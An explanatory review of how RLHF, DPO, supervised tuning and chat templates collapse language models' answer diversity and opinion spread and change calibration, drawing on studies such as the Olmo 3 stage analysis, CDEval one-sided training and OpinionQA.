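If the reward includes α ln π_ref(y), the optimum contains π_ref(y) raised to the power 1 + α/β. Without this term, which represents typicality bias, two equally good answers keep the reference model's ratio. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, so a 60/40 lean in the reference model becomes 94/6. These numbers are only illustrative, because *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from average log-probability per token and from helpfulness ratings, while the formula uses whole-reply probabilities and rewards on the Bradley-Terry scale. Familiar wording may also be clearer, in which case part of α reflects real quality that a correctness rating misses.

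Zhang and colleagues present the bias as a more fundamental cause of collapse than the training algorithm. But the effect of α in their exponent depends on how small β is, which suggests that the bias and the algorithm work together. The bias differs from ordinary error in that a perfectly estimated reward would preserve it and collecting more votes of the same kind would not remove it, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes.

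**Votes without a settled preference.** Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings do not reflect genuine preferences. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed a view on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. They also compared the scores that one person gave to two similar items in two datasets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, where the items were near-duplicates, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of cases. The PluriHarms prompts were less alike, and some pairs differed in meaning, but even for pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, the scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases. One PRISM rater scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

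Random votes would do little to prevent collapse. If half of all votes were coin flips, a true 80/20 split would show up as 65/35, which at β = 0.1 still becomes 99.8%. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent raters leaned in one direction. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the less consistent half of raters gave scores about 13 points lower, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. After exponentiation, reversing the majority can make a model give the opposite answer nearly every time. These were harm ratings rather than votes on political opinions, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters would produce a better reward model.

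Noise is also the best argument for sharpening. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree 37% of the time in the dataset they use, and that much of this is probably random error. If 63% of raters pick the more accurate of two replies and the rest make a mistake, a model should give the accurate reply nearly always, just as a jury's majority is more reliable than one juror. But if 63% favour a higher minimum wage and 37% sincerely don't, the reward model gets the same data, and the same sharpening removes a real minority view.

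### How closely training follows the formula

The formula describes the best policy, but training may stop well short of it. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) gives the shortfall as exactly β times the KL divergence from the current policy to the best one, the identity derived above. In the 80/20 example with β = 0.1, a policy that answers in the raters' own shares falls short by 0.23 units of reward, while a policy at 99/1 falls short by only 0.008. Nearly all of the gain therefore comes from moving from 80% to 99%, and almost none from going on to 99.9999%, so that last figure is better read as showing the direction of training than as predicting its result.

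The incentive is weak throughout for near-ties. Moving from an even split to the 98/2 that the formula prescribes for 51/49 votes at β = 0.01 gains only about 0.013 units. A reward model could easily be wrong by more than that, and the same exponential amplifies its errors. At β = 0.01, an error of 0.1 in the reward gap multiplies the odds by about 22,000. The tuned model could then become nearly unanimous for the side that narrowly lost the vote.

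The reward model is likely to make errors because it often has few ratings for each pair of responses. If only one rater judges each pair, every recorded vote is 100 to 0, and the reward model can infer an 80/20 split only by generalizing across similar pairs.

The penalty may not work as written. Computing the KL divergence exactly would require a sum over every possible text, so software estimates it from sampled responses. The estimate can enter training as a deduction from the reward or as a separate term in the loss. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examined four combinations of estimator and placement and found that only one gives the correct update on average, even when the model trains on fresh samples of its own. Another contributes nothing on average, so in expectation the run has no penalty, whatever β the developer sets. The version popularized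 by GRPO doesn't optimize the intended objective either. The experiments used maths and reasoning tasks, so they don't show how opinions would shift, but the analysis means that a run with a reported β may not apply the penalty the formula specifies for that β.

Real runs are also noisy. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) reports that reward did not rise steadily with distance from the starting model in RLHF runs at a range of penalty strengths.

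Some released models concentrate their answers as much as the formula predicts. When Jang and colleagues asked instruction-tuned models to choose evenly among options, more than 94% of calls returned the same option. In some cases its lead over the alternatives exceeded 14 nats of log-probability, compared with the 13.9 nats that the formula gives for an 80/20 split at β = 0.1. This doesn't prove that the cause is the same, because those models had gone through several kinds of training, some of which can narrow a model's answers without any preference votes, and the prompts asked for a random pick, not an opinion.

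### Preferring a response is not holding its opinion

The derivation also assumes that the share of raters who prefer a response equals the share who hold the opinion in it, and more careful training could not close this gap. Raters usually judge a whole reply, including its tone, length, clarity and fairness. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who scored the same neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Neither score measures the rater's opinion of Kanye West. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the reply could look balanced or evasive depending on what the rater had in mind.

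A difference in writing quality can also make a model look politically one-sided. Suppose raters divide evenly over two policies, but the best reply in favour of one is slightly better written and earns 0.5 more reward. At β = 0.1, tuning makes that reply e^5, or about 150, times as likely as a reply for the other side that was equally likely before tuning.

Some evidence suggests that opinions reach the reward model anyway. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) used seven open reward models to score each possible answer to survey questions, then converted the scores into shares with a softmax. The RLHF formula gives the same distribution at β = 1 with a neutral reference model. On questions from PRISM, the reward models' match with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. The models were more consistent in which demographic groups they matched best. On 493 questions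 from US opinion surveys, their rankings of groups by closeness of match had an average correlation of 0.67, with the closest match to people from the American South with less formal education.

Yang argues that any two reward models with the same preference rankings would produce the same language model. Under the formula, this is true only as β approaches zero, because at any larger β the size of each reward gap also matters. Yang's results make it plausible that tuning shifts opinions, but bare survey answers differ from the full replies that reward models usually score.

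The same arithmetic can also amplify a preference for balance over advocacy. Suppose 70% of raters choose a reply that explains all four income policies over one that argues for the minimum wage. With a neutral reference model and β = 0.1, the explanatory reply becomes nearly 5,000 times as likely as the one-sided reply. The model would give almost the same response every time, and that response would contain all four views.

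## What training data and each training stage contribute

A model's answers can collapse onto a few options without any reinforcement learning. In 2022 a widely read blog post described this in text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions. When people asked it for a random number up to 100, it strongly favoured 97, while the base model davinci spread its picks fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. When they asked "Are bugs real?", it often replied that there was no one answer to the question. The author blamed RLHF in the title, but published a correction after learning that OpenAI had not used it on this model.

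According to OpenAI's documentation, text-davinci-002 was actually trained by supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. The next version, text-davinci-003, was the one that did get trained with a reward model. When one reader asked it for random numbers, its picks looked closer to the base model's than text-davinci-002's did. This was a single informal test, but the result was the opposite of what the original title implied.

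The correction rules out reinforcement learning as the cause in this case, but not human ratings. Suppose a model writes equal numbers of replies favouring a higher minimum wage and favouring job training, and raters give top marks to 40% of the minimum-wage replies and 10% of the job-training replies. If the developer keeps only the top-rated replies, minimum-wage replies outnumber job-training replies four to one, and supervised training on them moves the model towards an 80/20 split. A second round with the new model gives 94/6, and a third gives 98.5/1.5. Training on top-rated replies can therefore concentrate answers much as training with a reward does, but more slowly.

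### Olmo 3, one stage at a time

Most comparisons of a base model with a finished assistant cannot separate the effects of the training stages in between. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, separated them by using Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developer releases the training data and a checkpoint after every stage. They compared 13 checkpoints with seven billion parameters each. One was the base model, and six came from two assistants, Think and Instruct, each saved after supervised tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. The other six, called RL-Zero, came from applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

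Each checkpoint generated 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, ranging from summarization and programming to questions about values. Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity mainly with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. They averaged the distance between the embeddings of all pairs of responses to the same prompt. The table gives the average change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

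| Models | Supervised tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of diversity happened before preference training began. Its supervised stage used about 2.3 million reasoned answers from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's supervised stage used about 2.2 million examples from a wider set of sources, including three generations of GPT models. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the stage at which diversity disappears depends on the data as well as the method, since both assistants went through the same three methods in the same order.

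Instruct's supervised stage started from Think's supervised checkpoint, not from the base model, so the comparison in the table is not a clean one. That stage raised diversity from 38% of the base model's level to 62%, which means that more supervised training on broader data can undo part of a collapse. But the two datasets also differed in other ways. For instance, Instruct's left out the reasoning and added examples of calling software functions. The number of teachers is a plausible explanation for the gap, but nobody has yet varied it alone.

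The 23 points of diversity that Instruct lost during DPO were more than a third of the 62 it had left when that stage began. Think lost about a tenth of its remaining diversity. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that once a model has collapsed, the preferred and rejected responses are both close to what it would write anyway, so DPO has little difference between them to train on. If so, DPO's small effect on Think is weak evidence of what it would do to a model that still had a range of answers.

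Reward may also have contributed to the large loss of spread at the supervised stage, because the teachers had gone through reinforcement learning or preference tuning. If a teacher recommends a higher minimum wage in 95% of its replies, the student minimizes its log loss by doing so at the same rate. Some of the 62 points may therefore come from narrowing that reward had already caused in another company's model. Testing this would require running the same supervised stage on answers from many different people, and the Olmo 3 checkpoints include no such run.

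The RL-Zero result is weaker evidence than it seems that reinforcement learning preserves diversity. Most of these runs changed the model very little, and a model that still behaves like the base model will be about as varied. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model was right 56% of the time on its first attempt. The RL-Zero models scored between 50% and 61%, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

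A longer, more informative run on programming tasks raised the share of HumanEval problems solved at the first attempt from 1.6% to 66.5%. The diversity of all its programs stayed about the same (0.41 for the base model and 0.44 after training), but diversity among the programs that worked fell from 0.12 to 0.07. This fits the earlier argument that a pass/fail reward concentrates a model on the correct answers it already produces most often. These runs do not bear directly on preference tuning, because their rewards came mainly from checks on maths, code and formatting, not from people choosing between opinions.

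All these figures also depend on how the researchers sampled. They used a temperature of 0.6, which sharpens every distribution. At that temperature, a model with an 80/20 split between two tokens would choose the first about 91% of the time. They also tested the base model at a temperature of 1, with a different cut-off for unlikely tokens, and found it only somewhat more diverse. They did not report the same check for the tuned models.

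### Removing errors and narrowing right answers

Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, both across all 16 responses and among only the correct ones, because a drop in diversity does no harm if the missing answers were wrong. If diversity falls about as much among the correct responses as across all of them, the model has narrowed its range of right answers. If it hardly falls among the correct ones, tuning has mostly removed mistakes.

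On MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, diversity across all responses fell from 0.291 in the base model to 0.089 in the final Think model, a drop of 0.202. Among correct responses it fell from 0.196 to 0.064, a drop of 0.132, so about 65% of the loss was narrowing among correct answers. The same calculation gives 62% for Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues put this share at 38% in their discussion, but that looks like the share due to errors.

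The share of the lost variety that came from narrowing among correct responses differed greatly between tasks. It was 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a response obeys instructions such as a word limit, and 57% to 64% in maths. It was below 10% on HumanEval, where the base model seldom wrote a working program and most of its variety was among incorrect ones.

Narrowing the range of a model's correct answers weakens methods that depend on varied samples. One such method is majority voting, in which a model answers the same question many times and the most common answer is used. With 16 samples, voting raised the base model's GSM8K score by 24 points and the RL-Zero models' scores by 22 to 26. It raised Think's score by only 0.4 points, but Think was already at 93% and had little room to improve. Voting also helped Think less when the models had similar accuracy. On a set of algebra problems,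 an RL-Zero model and the final Think model with its reasoning switched off both scored about 49%. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and it gained 15 points from voting, compared with 7 for Think.

Voting lowered every model's score on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The base model's score fell from 10.0% to 8.6%, while the final Instruct model's fell only from 8.1% to 8.0%. The most common answer was evidently wrong before any tuning began, although Karouzos and colleagues read the decline as collapse amplifying an error. On a contested question, voting would have no error to correct and would return only the most common answer.

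### The format of the prompt

Diversity also depends on how the prompt is formatted. Chat software normally wraps a user's message in a template, with special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five instruction-tuned models the same requests with and without the template. Output was more varied without it in 41 of 45 comparisons across nine tasks. Llama-3-8B's completions of short everyday stories were twice as far apart on average without the template (0.38 against 0.19).

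One of the five models, Tulu-3-8B-SFT, had received only supervised tuning, and the template reduced its diversity on eight of the nine tasks, so this effect does not require reward either. Yun and colleagues also replaced the official markers with meaningless ones, and then removed them but kept the plain words "user" and "assistant". Both versions still produced less variety than the bare request. The most likely explanation is that tuning teaches a model a narrow way of answering and that anything resembling a chat triggers it.

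Asking for variety inside the template had mixed results. When Yun and colleagues told a small Llama model to be creative, the entropy of its news topics rose from 0.32 to 1.58, close to the 1.68 it reached with a plain prompt. But its everyday stories hardly changed, and the entropy of its book recommendations fell from 2.15 to 0.95. Raising the temperature increased diversity much less with the template than without it.

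Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with three billion parameters on chat-formatted examples. It solved 39% of GSM8K problems when prompted with the chat template but 24% with plain prompts, compared with 26% for the base model. Plain prompts therefore seem to restore the base model's variety partly by making the fine-tuned model behave like the base model again. But when they fine-tuned on the same examples without any template, the model solved 44% and was still more diverse than the templated one on most tasks. At least in a small model, then, good answers do not require the template that reduces diversity.

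These results qualify Karouzos and colleagues' claim that collapse is in a model's weights and can't be fixed when the model is used. Their evidence comes from Think, which normally reasons at length before it answers. They switched the reasoning off and concluded that diversity did not recover on any task. But in their own figures, diversity roughly doubled on the three summarization tasks, though the quality of the summaries dropped sharply. On value questions, diversity rose only from 0.091 to 0.102. The experiment left the rest of the chat format unchanged, so it is compatible with Yun and colleagues' finding that the same weights can give narrower or broader output depending on how the prompt is formatted. However, Yun and colleagues tested stories, factual explanations and recommendations, so it remains open whether a plain prompt would bring back minority opinions.

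### Distance between texts is not distance between views

The Olmo 3 study's closest test of contested questions uses prompts from PRISM, many of which concern values or controversial subjects. On these prompts, both Think and Instruct lost 78% of the base model's diversity. Supervised tuning accounted for 75 percentage points of the loss in Think and 65 in Instruct, while DPO accounted for 3 and 11. If embedding diversity were a good measure of viewpoint diversity, preference tuning would be a minor cause of collapse on the questions where it should matter most.

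But embeddings mainly reflect topic and wording. "The government should raise the minimum wage" and "The government should not raise the minimum wage" share a topic and differ by only one word, so a general-purpose embedding model is likely to place them close together. Two essays in favour of a higher minimum wage may be far apart if one is about rents and the other about the 1930s. A model could therefore go from arguing both sides to arguing one with little change in this measure, or lose most of its measured diversity with no change in the opinions it expresses. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that they can detect narrowing but cannot tell which perspectives disappear.

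Their second measure uses a classifier that judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. A score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh implications. On PRISM the base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. By this measure, Think's responses disagreed with one another almost as much as the base model's did, despite the 78% fall in embedding distance. The measure is crude, since it compares each sentence only with the one in the same position in another response, and a high score could reflect either a range of opinions or incoherence.

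Some of the base model's variety on these prompts probably had no value. A language model acting as judge picked the final assistants' replies over the base model's in more than 90% of comparisons. The base model also repeated itself far more, scoring 0.24 on a 0-to-1 scale of distinct word sequences, while the two assistants scored 0.70 or higher. Replies that loop or wander off the subject can be far apart in embedding space without expressing any view. Because PRISM prompts have no answer key, replies to them can't be split into errors and right answers, as they were for maths.

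### Training on one side of a value

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) measured stance directly by controlling what the training favoured. They used CDEval, which has 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable actions that reflect opposite sides of one of six cultural dimensions. One question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, which separates people who avoid uncertainty from people who tolerate it. The other dimensions include individualism versus collectivism and deference to authority versus equal voice.

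For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model towards each side, making twelve copies per model. They ran supervised tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama-3.1. They then tested each copy with three kinds of prompt, using questions it had not trained on. A neutral prompt showed which side the model favoured by default. A steering prompt told it to answer according to a given side. A recognition prompt described one side and asked which of the two actions matched. A question counted as a success for steering or recognition only if the model got both sides right.

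| Llama-3.1, average of twelve copies | Before | After one-sided supervised tuning | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Recognizes both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Follows instructions to take either side | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |

The starting default is 50% because every question counts once for each side. After training, the models favoured the trained side on almost every question, including those about work and family, which the training had left out. They also kept choosing that side when told to choose the other. Supervised tuning alone was enough to cause this.

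Dierking and colleagues ask whether such a model can't identify the opposing answer or won't give it. Because recognition and steerability fell together, they take the result to mean that refusal explains only a small share of the failures. The recognition score suggests a third possibility. Random guessing would get both sides right about 25% of the time, and picking the trained action regardless of the question would score zero. The trained models scored 11%, worse than guessing. They seem to have learned a habit of picking one kind of action that is strong enough to override the prompt, which is different from forgetting what the other side thinks.

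Training also made the models less compliant in free text. The researchers removed the two options and asked Llama-3.1 to argue for the opposing side in its own words, and a language model rated the answers on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full compliance. The average fell from 6.28 before training to 5.12 after it. The trained models still leaned towards the side they were told to take, even though they almost never chose it from a list. The models' default free-text answers also shifted, from a balanced 4.0 to 6.1 in favour of the trained side, although the models had trained only on multiple-choice questions.

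The last column of the table shows a partial remedy. Dierking and colleagues trained the collapsed models further, using only recognition questions about both sides and no steering instructions. Recognition and steerability rose above 90% after a small number of updates, while the default stayed on the trained side for 90% of questions. In one of the twelve copies, however, the default stayed on that side for only 35%. The recognition and steering prompts also have similar wording, so some of the improvement may come from practice with the format. Still, the result shows that a developer can restore a model's ability to voice the other side without giving up its one-sided default.

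RLHF and DPO also shifted defaults. Dierking and colleagues define β as the inverse of the penalty strength, so their settings of 5 and 1,000 correspond to strengths of 0.2 and 0.001. With RLHF, the model favoured the trained side on 52% of questions at a strength of 0.2, 69% at 0.05, and between 86% and 96% at 0.02 and below. With a strong penalty, the models tended to stay on the side the original model preferred, as expected when that preference outweighs a small difference in reward.

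With DPO, the default became almost completely one-sided at every penalty strength tested, but steerability stayed above 80% at a strength of 2 and fell below 25% at 0.05. A strong penalty may therefore preserve a model's ability to express a view even where it fails to keep that view in the default. The free-text results for RLHF do not fit this pattern neatly, since the models trained with weaker penalties were easier to steer.

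### Disagreement in the labels

Dierking and colleagues also trained reward models on divided opinion by reversing the preference on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions. At the weakest penalty, RLHF moved the default to the trained side on 92% of questions with unanimous labels, 93% with the 75/25 labels, and 70% with the 55/45 labels.

The 70% is the share of questions on which the model gives the trained side more probability, whether 51% or 99%, so it does not show how the model splits its probability on any one question. The language models probably followed their reward models question by question. Reward models trained on 75/25 labels gave the majority's side the higher score on at least 90% of new questions from the trained subjects, so the minority's votes were nearly lost before the language model received any reward. Those trained on 55/45 labels did so on only about two-thirds.

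The effects were weaker on real political questions. Dierking and colleagues used 719 Pew survey questions on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans gave opposite answers. Before tuning, Llama-3.1 sided with the liberal majority on 82% of the test questions and could follow instructions to take either side on only 46%. After one-sided supervised tuning, the model sided with the trained group by default on an average of 93% of questions, and steerability fell to 31%. Recognition rose from 13% to 33%, whereas it had fallen sharply on the cultural questions. The link between losing recognition and losing steerability may therefore be partly specific to CDEval, where GPT-4 wrote the questions and each pair of actions contrasts the same two values.

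### How much to blame on reward

Supervised tuning and preference tuning can both make a model's answers nearly unanimous, but they need different data to do so. Supervised tuning trains the model to match the shares in its examples, so it produces near-unanimity only when the examples are nearly unanimous, as they were in Dierking and colleagues' experiment and probably were in much of what two teachers wrote for Olmo 3. Preference tuning needs only a majority, because a small β raises the raters' shares to a high power. A direct test would use the same 75/25 labels for both methods and compare the probability each model gives the minority answer. Dierking and colleagues used only one-sided labels for supervised tuning, so the claim that only preference tuning amplifies a majority still rests more on the mathematics than on a side-by-side experiment.

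The order of the stages matters for any repair because equal rewards preserve the reference model's lean, and the reference model has usually already been through supervised tuning. If supervised tuning cuts a basic income from 15% of a model's answers to the income question to 1%, a reward that treats all four policies equally will leave it at 1%. Restoring the other 14 points would require different supervised data.

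## Calibration before and after tuning

Researchers have compared tuned models with their base models on survey questions and factual questions. The survey questions test whether a model's distribution of answers matches the public's, and the factual questions test whether its confidence matches its accuracy.

### Survey answers

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of base and tuned models. They built the OpinionQA dataset from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in 15 Pew Research polls, along with the answers of Americans in 60 demographic groups. They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, four base models and five tuned on human feedback. They measured the spread of each model's answers from the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters, leaving out the option to refuse.

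Survey options are often ordered, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and total variation ignores the order. If everyone answers "a great deal", a model that always outputs "a fair amount" scores as badly as one that always outputs "not at all". Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far along the scale probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. They converted it into a score where 1 is a perfect match. The table gives the scores of three OpenAI models for some of the groups.

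| Match with | davinci (base) | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.758 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.708 |

text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with a reward model, matched every one of these groups less well than the base model did. The closest match moved from moderates to liberals and from low-income to high-income people, but even the match with liberals fell from 0.774 to 0.721. The tuned model typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, so tuning had removed most of the spread of opinions rather than replacing one group's spread with another's.

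To see which option text-davinci-003 chose, Santurkar and colleagues adjusted each political group's answer distribution so that the most popular answer took nearly the whole share. On contentious topics, the model's answers came close to the adjusted distributions for liberals and moderates. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Recording only the most common answer would have made the model look highly representative of Democrats, even though its answers left out Democrats who disagreed with most of their party.

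These scores don't show that base models have learned what people think. The best match with moderates, 0.822, came from ada, a small and weak base model. Most models moved closer to a group when prompted to answer as a member of it, but ada did not. It may simply have spread its probability widely across the answer options, and a wide spread is never very far from the answers of a divided public.

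Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, applied the same approach to other countries. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from two international surveys. They tested one Anthropic model trained with RLHF and Constitutional AI, a method that uses a written list of principles to guide training. On a question offering a choice between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it.

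Naming a country in the prompt changed the model's answers but did not make them representative of that country. On whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model by default assigned a probability of 0.8% to "morally unacceptable". When the prompt asked how someone from Russia would answer, that probability rose to 73.9%, although only about 31% of Russians chose that option. With the same prompt, the model assigned 0.5% to "morally acceptable", which 42% of Russians chose.

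Durmus and colleagues did not compare against a base model, so these examples can't show that tuning caused the concentration. They did vary the amount of RLHF training and found no strong effect on whose opinions the model's answers resembled. But a model's answers can become much more concentrated and still be closest to those of the same countries.

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. They described a population or a random process to each model and asked for one answer from it, such as that of a person from Uruguay. They then measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's probabilities and the true share of each answer. Each table cell gives the base model's divergence first and the tuned model's second.

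| Task | Gemma | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| International surveys (GlobalOpinionQA) | 0.094 → 0.270 | 0.088 → 0.274 | 0.108 → 0.163 |
| UK residents' political opinions | 0.147 → 0.436 | 0.127 → 0.434 | 0.155 → 0.242 |
| Interest in particular books | 0.063 → 0.328 | 0.088 → 0.344 | 0.061 → 0.247 |
| Personality questionnaire | 0.126 → 0.347 | 0.093 → 0.405 | 0.087 → 0.131 |
| Film ratings, good or bad | 0.032 → 0.134 | 0.028 → 0.122 | 0.035 → 0.086 |
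| Whether a number belongs to a set | 0.049 → 0.138 | 0.043 → 0.131 | 0.060 → 0.094 |
| Colour of a ball drawn from an urn | 0.071 → 0.185 | 0.059 → 0.198 | 0.124 → 0.086 |

The tuned model was further from the target in 20 of the 21 comparisons. Sorensen and colleagues write that this happened on all tasks, but Llama moved closer to the target on the urn task after tuning. For scale, in the income example an even split is 0.08 bits from the survey, and the model that puts 99% on one answer is 0.24 bits away (0.05 and 0.17 with natural logarithms).

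The urn task involves no opinions. In one example, an urn holds six yellow balls, four orange, two blue and one red, and the model must name the colour of a ball drawn at random. A model that always answers "yellow" makes the best single guess but simulates a random draw very poorly. Tuned Gemma and Qwen did much worse than their base models on this task too, so at least part of tuning's effect on survey answers is probably a general, non-political tendency to concentrate on the most likely answer.

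The base models' better scores may not reflect much knowledge either. For that urn, an even split among the four colours, which ignores the number of balls, is about 0.07 bits from the true shares, or 0.05 with natural logarithms. Base Gemma and Qwen averaged 0.071 and 0.059 over all the urns. If the other urns were similar, the two models did little better than an even split would have.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair. The base models put only about half their probability on valid answers, and the researchers rescaled that half to 100% before scoring. The tuned models received a chat-formatted prompt and the base models a plain one, and Yun and colleagues found that the chat format alone can narrow a model's answers. The table therefore compares the models roughly as people use them, and some of the difference may come from the prompt. Small samples are a lesser concern. In one example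 from the UK data, every share is a multiple of 4%, which suggests about 25 respondents, but the resulting noise affects both versions of a model and can't explain a rise from 0.127 to 0.434.

### Predicting one person's answers

Sorensen and colleagues also showed each model several of one person's answers and asked it to predict the next. On the World Values Survey, tuning barely lowered Gemma's accuracy, from 42.1% to 40.4%. But the average log loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10, which means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to people's actual answers fell from 22% to under 2%. Accuracy doesn't reflect this drop because it depends only on whether the model's top choice is right, not on how much probability the model leaves for the other answers.

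The same predictions can test confidence calibration on matters of opinion, because the correct answer is whatever that person chose. The table shows the expected calibration error before and after tuning.

| Prediction about one person | Gemma | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey answer | 0.015 → 0.223 | 0.020 → 0.191 | 0.012 → 0.024 |
| Agreement with a political statement | 0.069 → 0.239 | 0.050 → 0.198 | 0.084 → 0.055 |
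| Preferred chatbot reply | 0.041 → 0.194 | 0.046 → 0.189 | 0.075 → 0.049 |
| Preferred flight | 0.040 → 0.271 | 0.035 → 0.228 | 0.070 → 0.038 |
| Whether a number belongs to a set | 0.029 → 0.163 | 0.026 → 0.108 | 0.024 → 0.017 |

Tuning worsened calibration on all five datasets for Gemma and Qwen but improved it on four for Llama. Sorensen and colleagues attribute the decline in Gemma and Qwen to heavy instruction-tuning, and Llama's tuning may have been lighter, but they did not test this. Llama's results show that post-training does not always harm calibration. Its two kinds of calibration also moved in opposite directions. Tuning improved its calibration when it predicted an individual's agreement with political statements but moved it further from the shares of UK residents holding each opinion. However, the first test included examples in the prompt and the second did not.

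### Factual questions

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that Anthropic's largest base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions if the prompt listed the options with letters. Calibration improved with model size and with example questions in the prompt. Versions tuned with RLHF looked miscalibrated, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on several tests.

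A temperature of 2.5 divides the log-odds between any two options by 2.5, so a 99% to 1% split becomes 86% to 14%. A single temperature can correct a model only if tuning has multiplied the log-odds by a similar factor on most questions. The tuned models must therefore have kept most of the information about which answers were doubtful.

The same correction would do less for a contested question. With a neutral reference model and β = 0.1, the optimal policy turns an 80/20 split among raters into odds of 4^10 to 1. A temperature of 2.5 reduces these to 4^4, or 256 to 1, and restoring the 80/20 split would take a temperature of 10. No temperature changes the order of the answers, so this correction can't help a model whose most probable answer is one that most people reject.

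OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training. On part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the calibration error was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 for the tuned one. Both figures are small partly because they average the error over all four options instead of measuring only the top choice. If a model always gives its top choice 90% and is right 80% of the time, the gap is 0.10 for the top choice but averages 0.033 for the other three, so the mean of all four is 0.05. If the tuned GPT-4 was overconfident at every confidence level, its error on the more usual measure, which counts only the top choice, would have been nearer 0.15.

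GPT-4 was far better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on questions for the US medical licensing exam. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability. Greater accuracy alone can produce such an improvement. A model that is certain of every answer has a calibration error of one minus its accuracy, so the error shrinks as the model gets more answers right, even if it never becomes less certain. This can't happen on a contested question, which has no correct answer.

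Later OpenAI models also gave extreme probabilities. In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o Mini had a raw confidence of 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions and GPT-4o on 22.7%. After a statistical correction, GPT-4o's calibration error was at most 4.8% on every benchmark. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) predicted a separate temperature for each token because RLHF does not shift calibration by the same amount everywhere. They report improvements of 10% to 50% over earlier corrections.

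Developers can often correct a tuned model's overconfidence on factual questions without changing the model itself, but they need examples with known answers. For contested questions, the nearest substitute is survey data, and a developer would first have to decide whose survey to use.

### Open-ended answers

Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether overconfidence also appears when a model writes its own answer. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. In more than 650 tests on trivia and maths, many instruction-tuned models were overconfident, while the base models that answered directly were not. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the base model and the version with only supervised tuning were better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO. The theory of scoring rules predicts this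 result, but the comparison covers only one model family.

Reasoning before answering changed the results. On maths problems, base models that reasoned first were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a weak plurality of the samples. Tuned models that reasoned first were underconfident on GSM8K's school maths problems and overconfident on harder competition problems. Many current models reason at length, so they could be either underconfident or overconfident.

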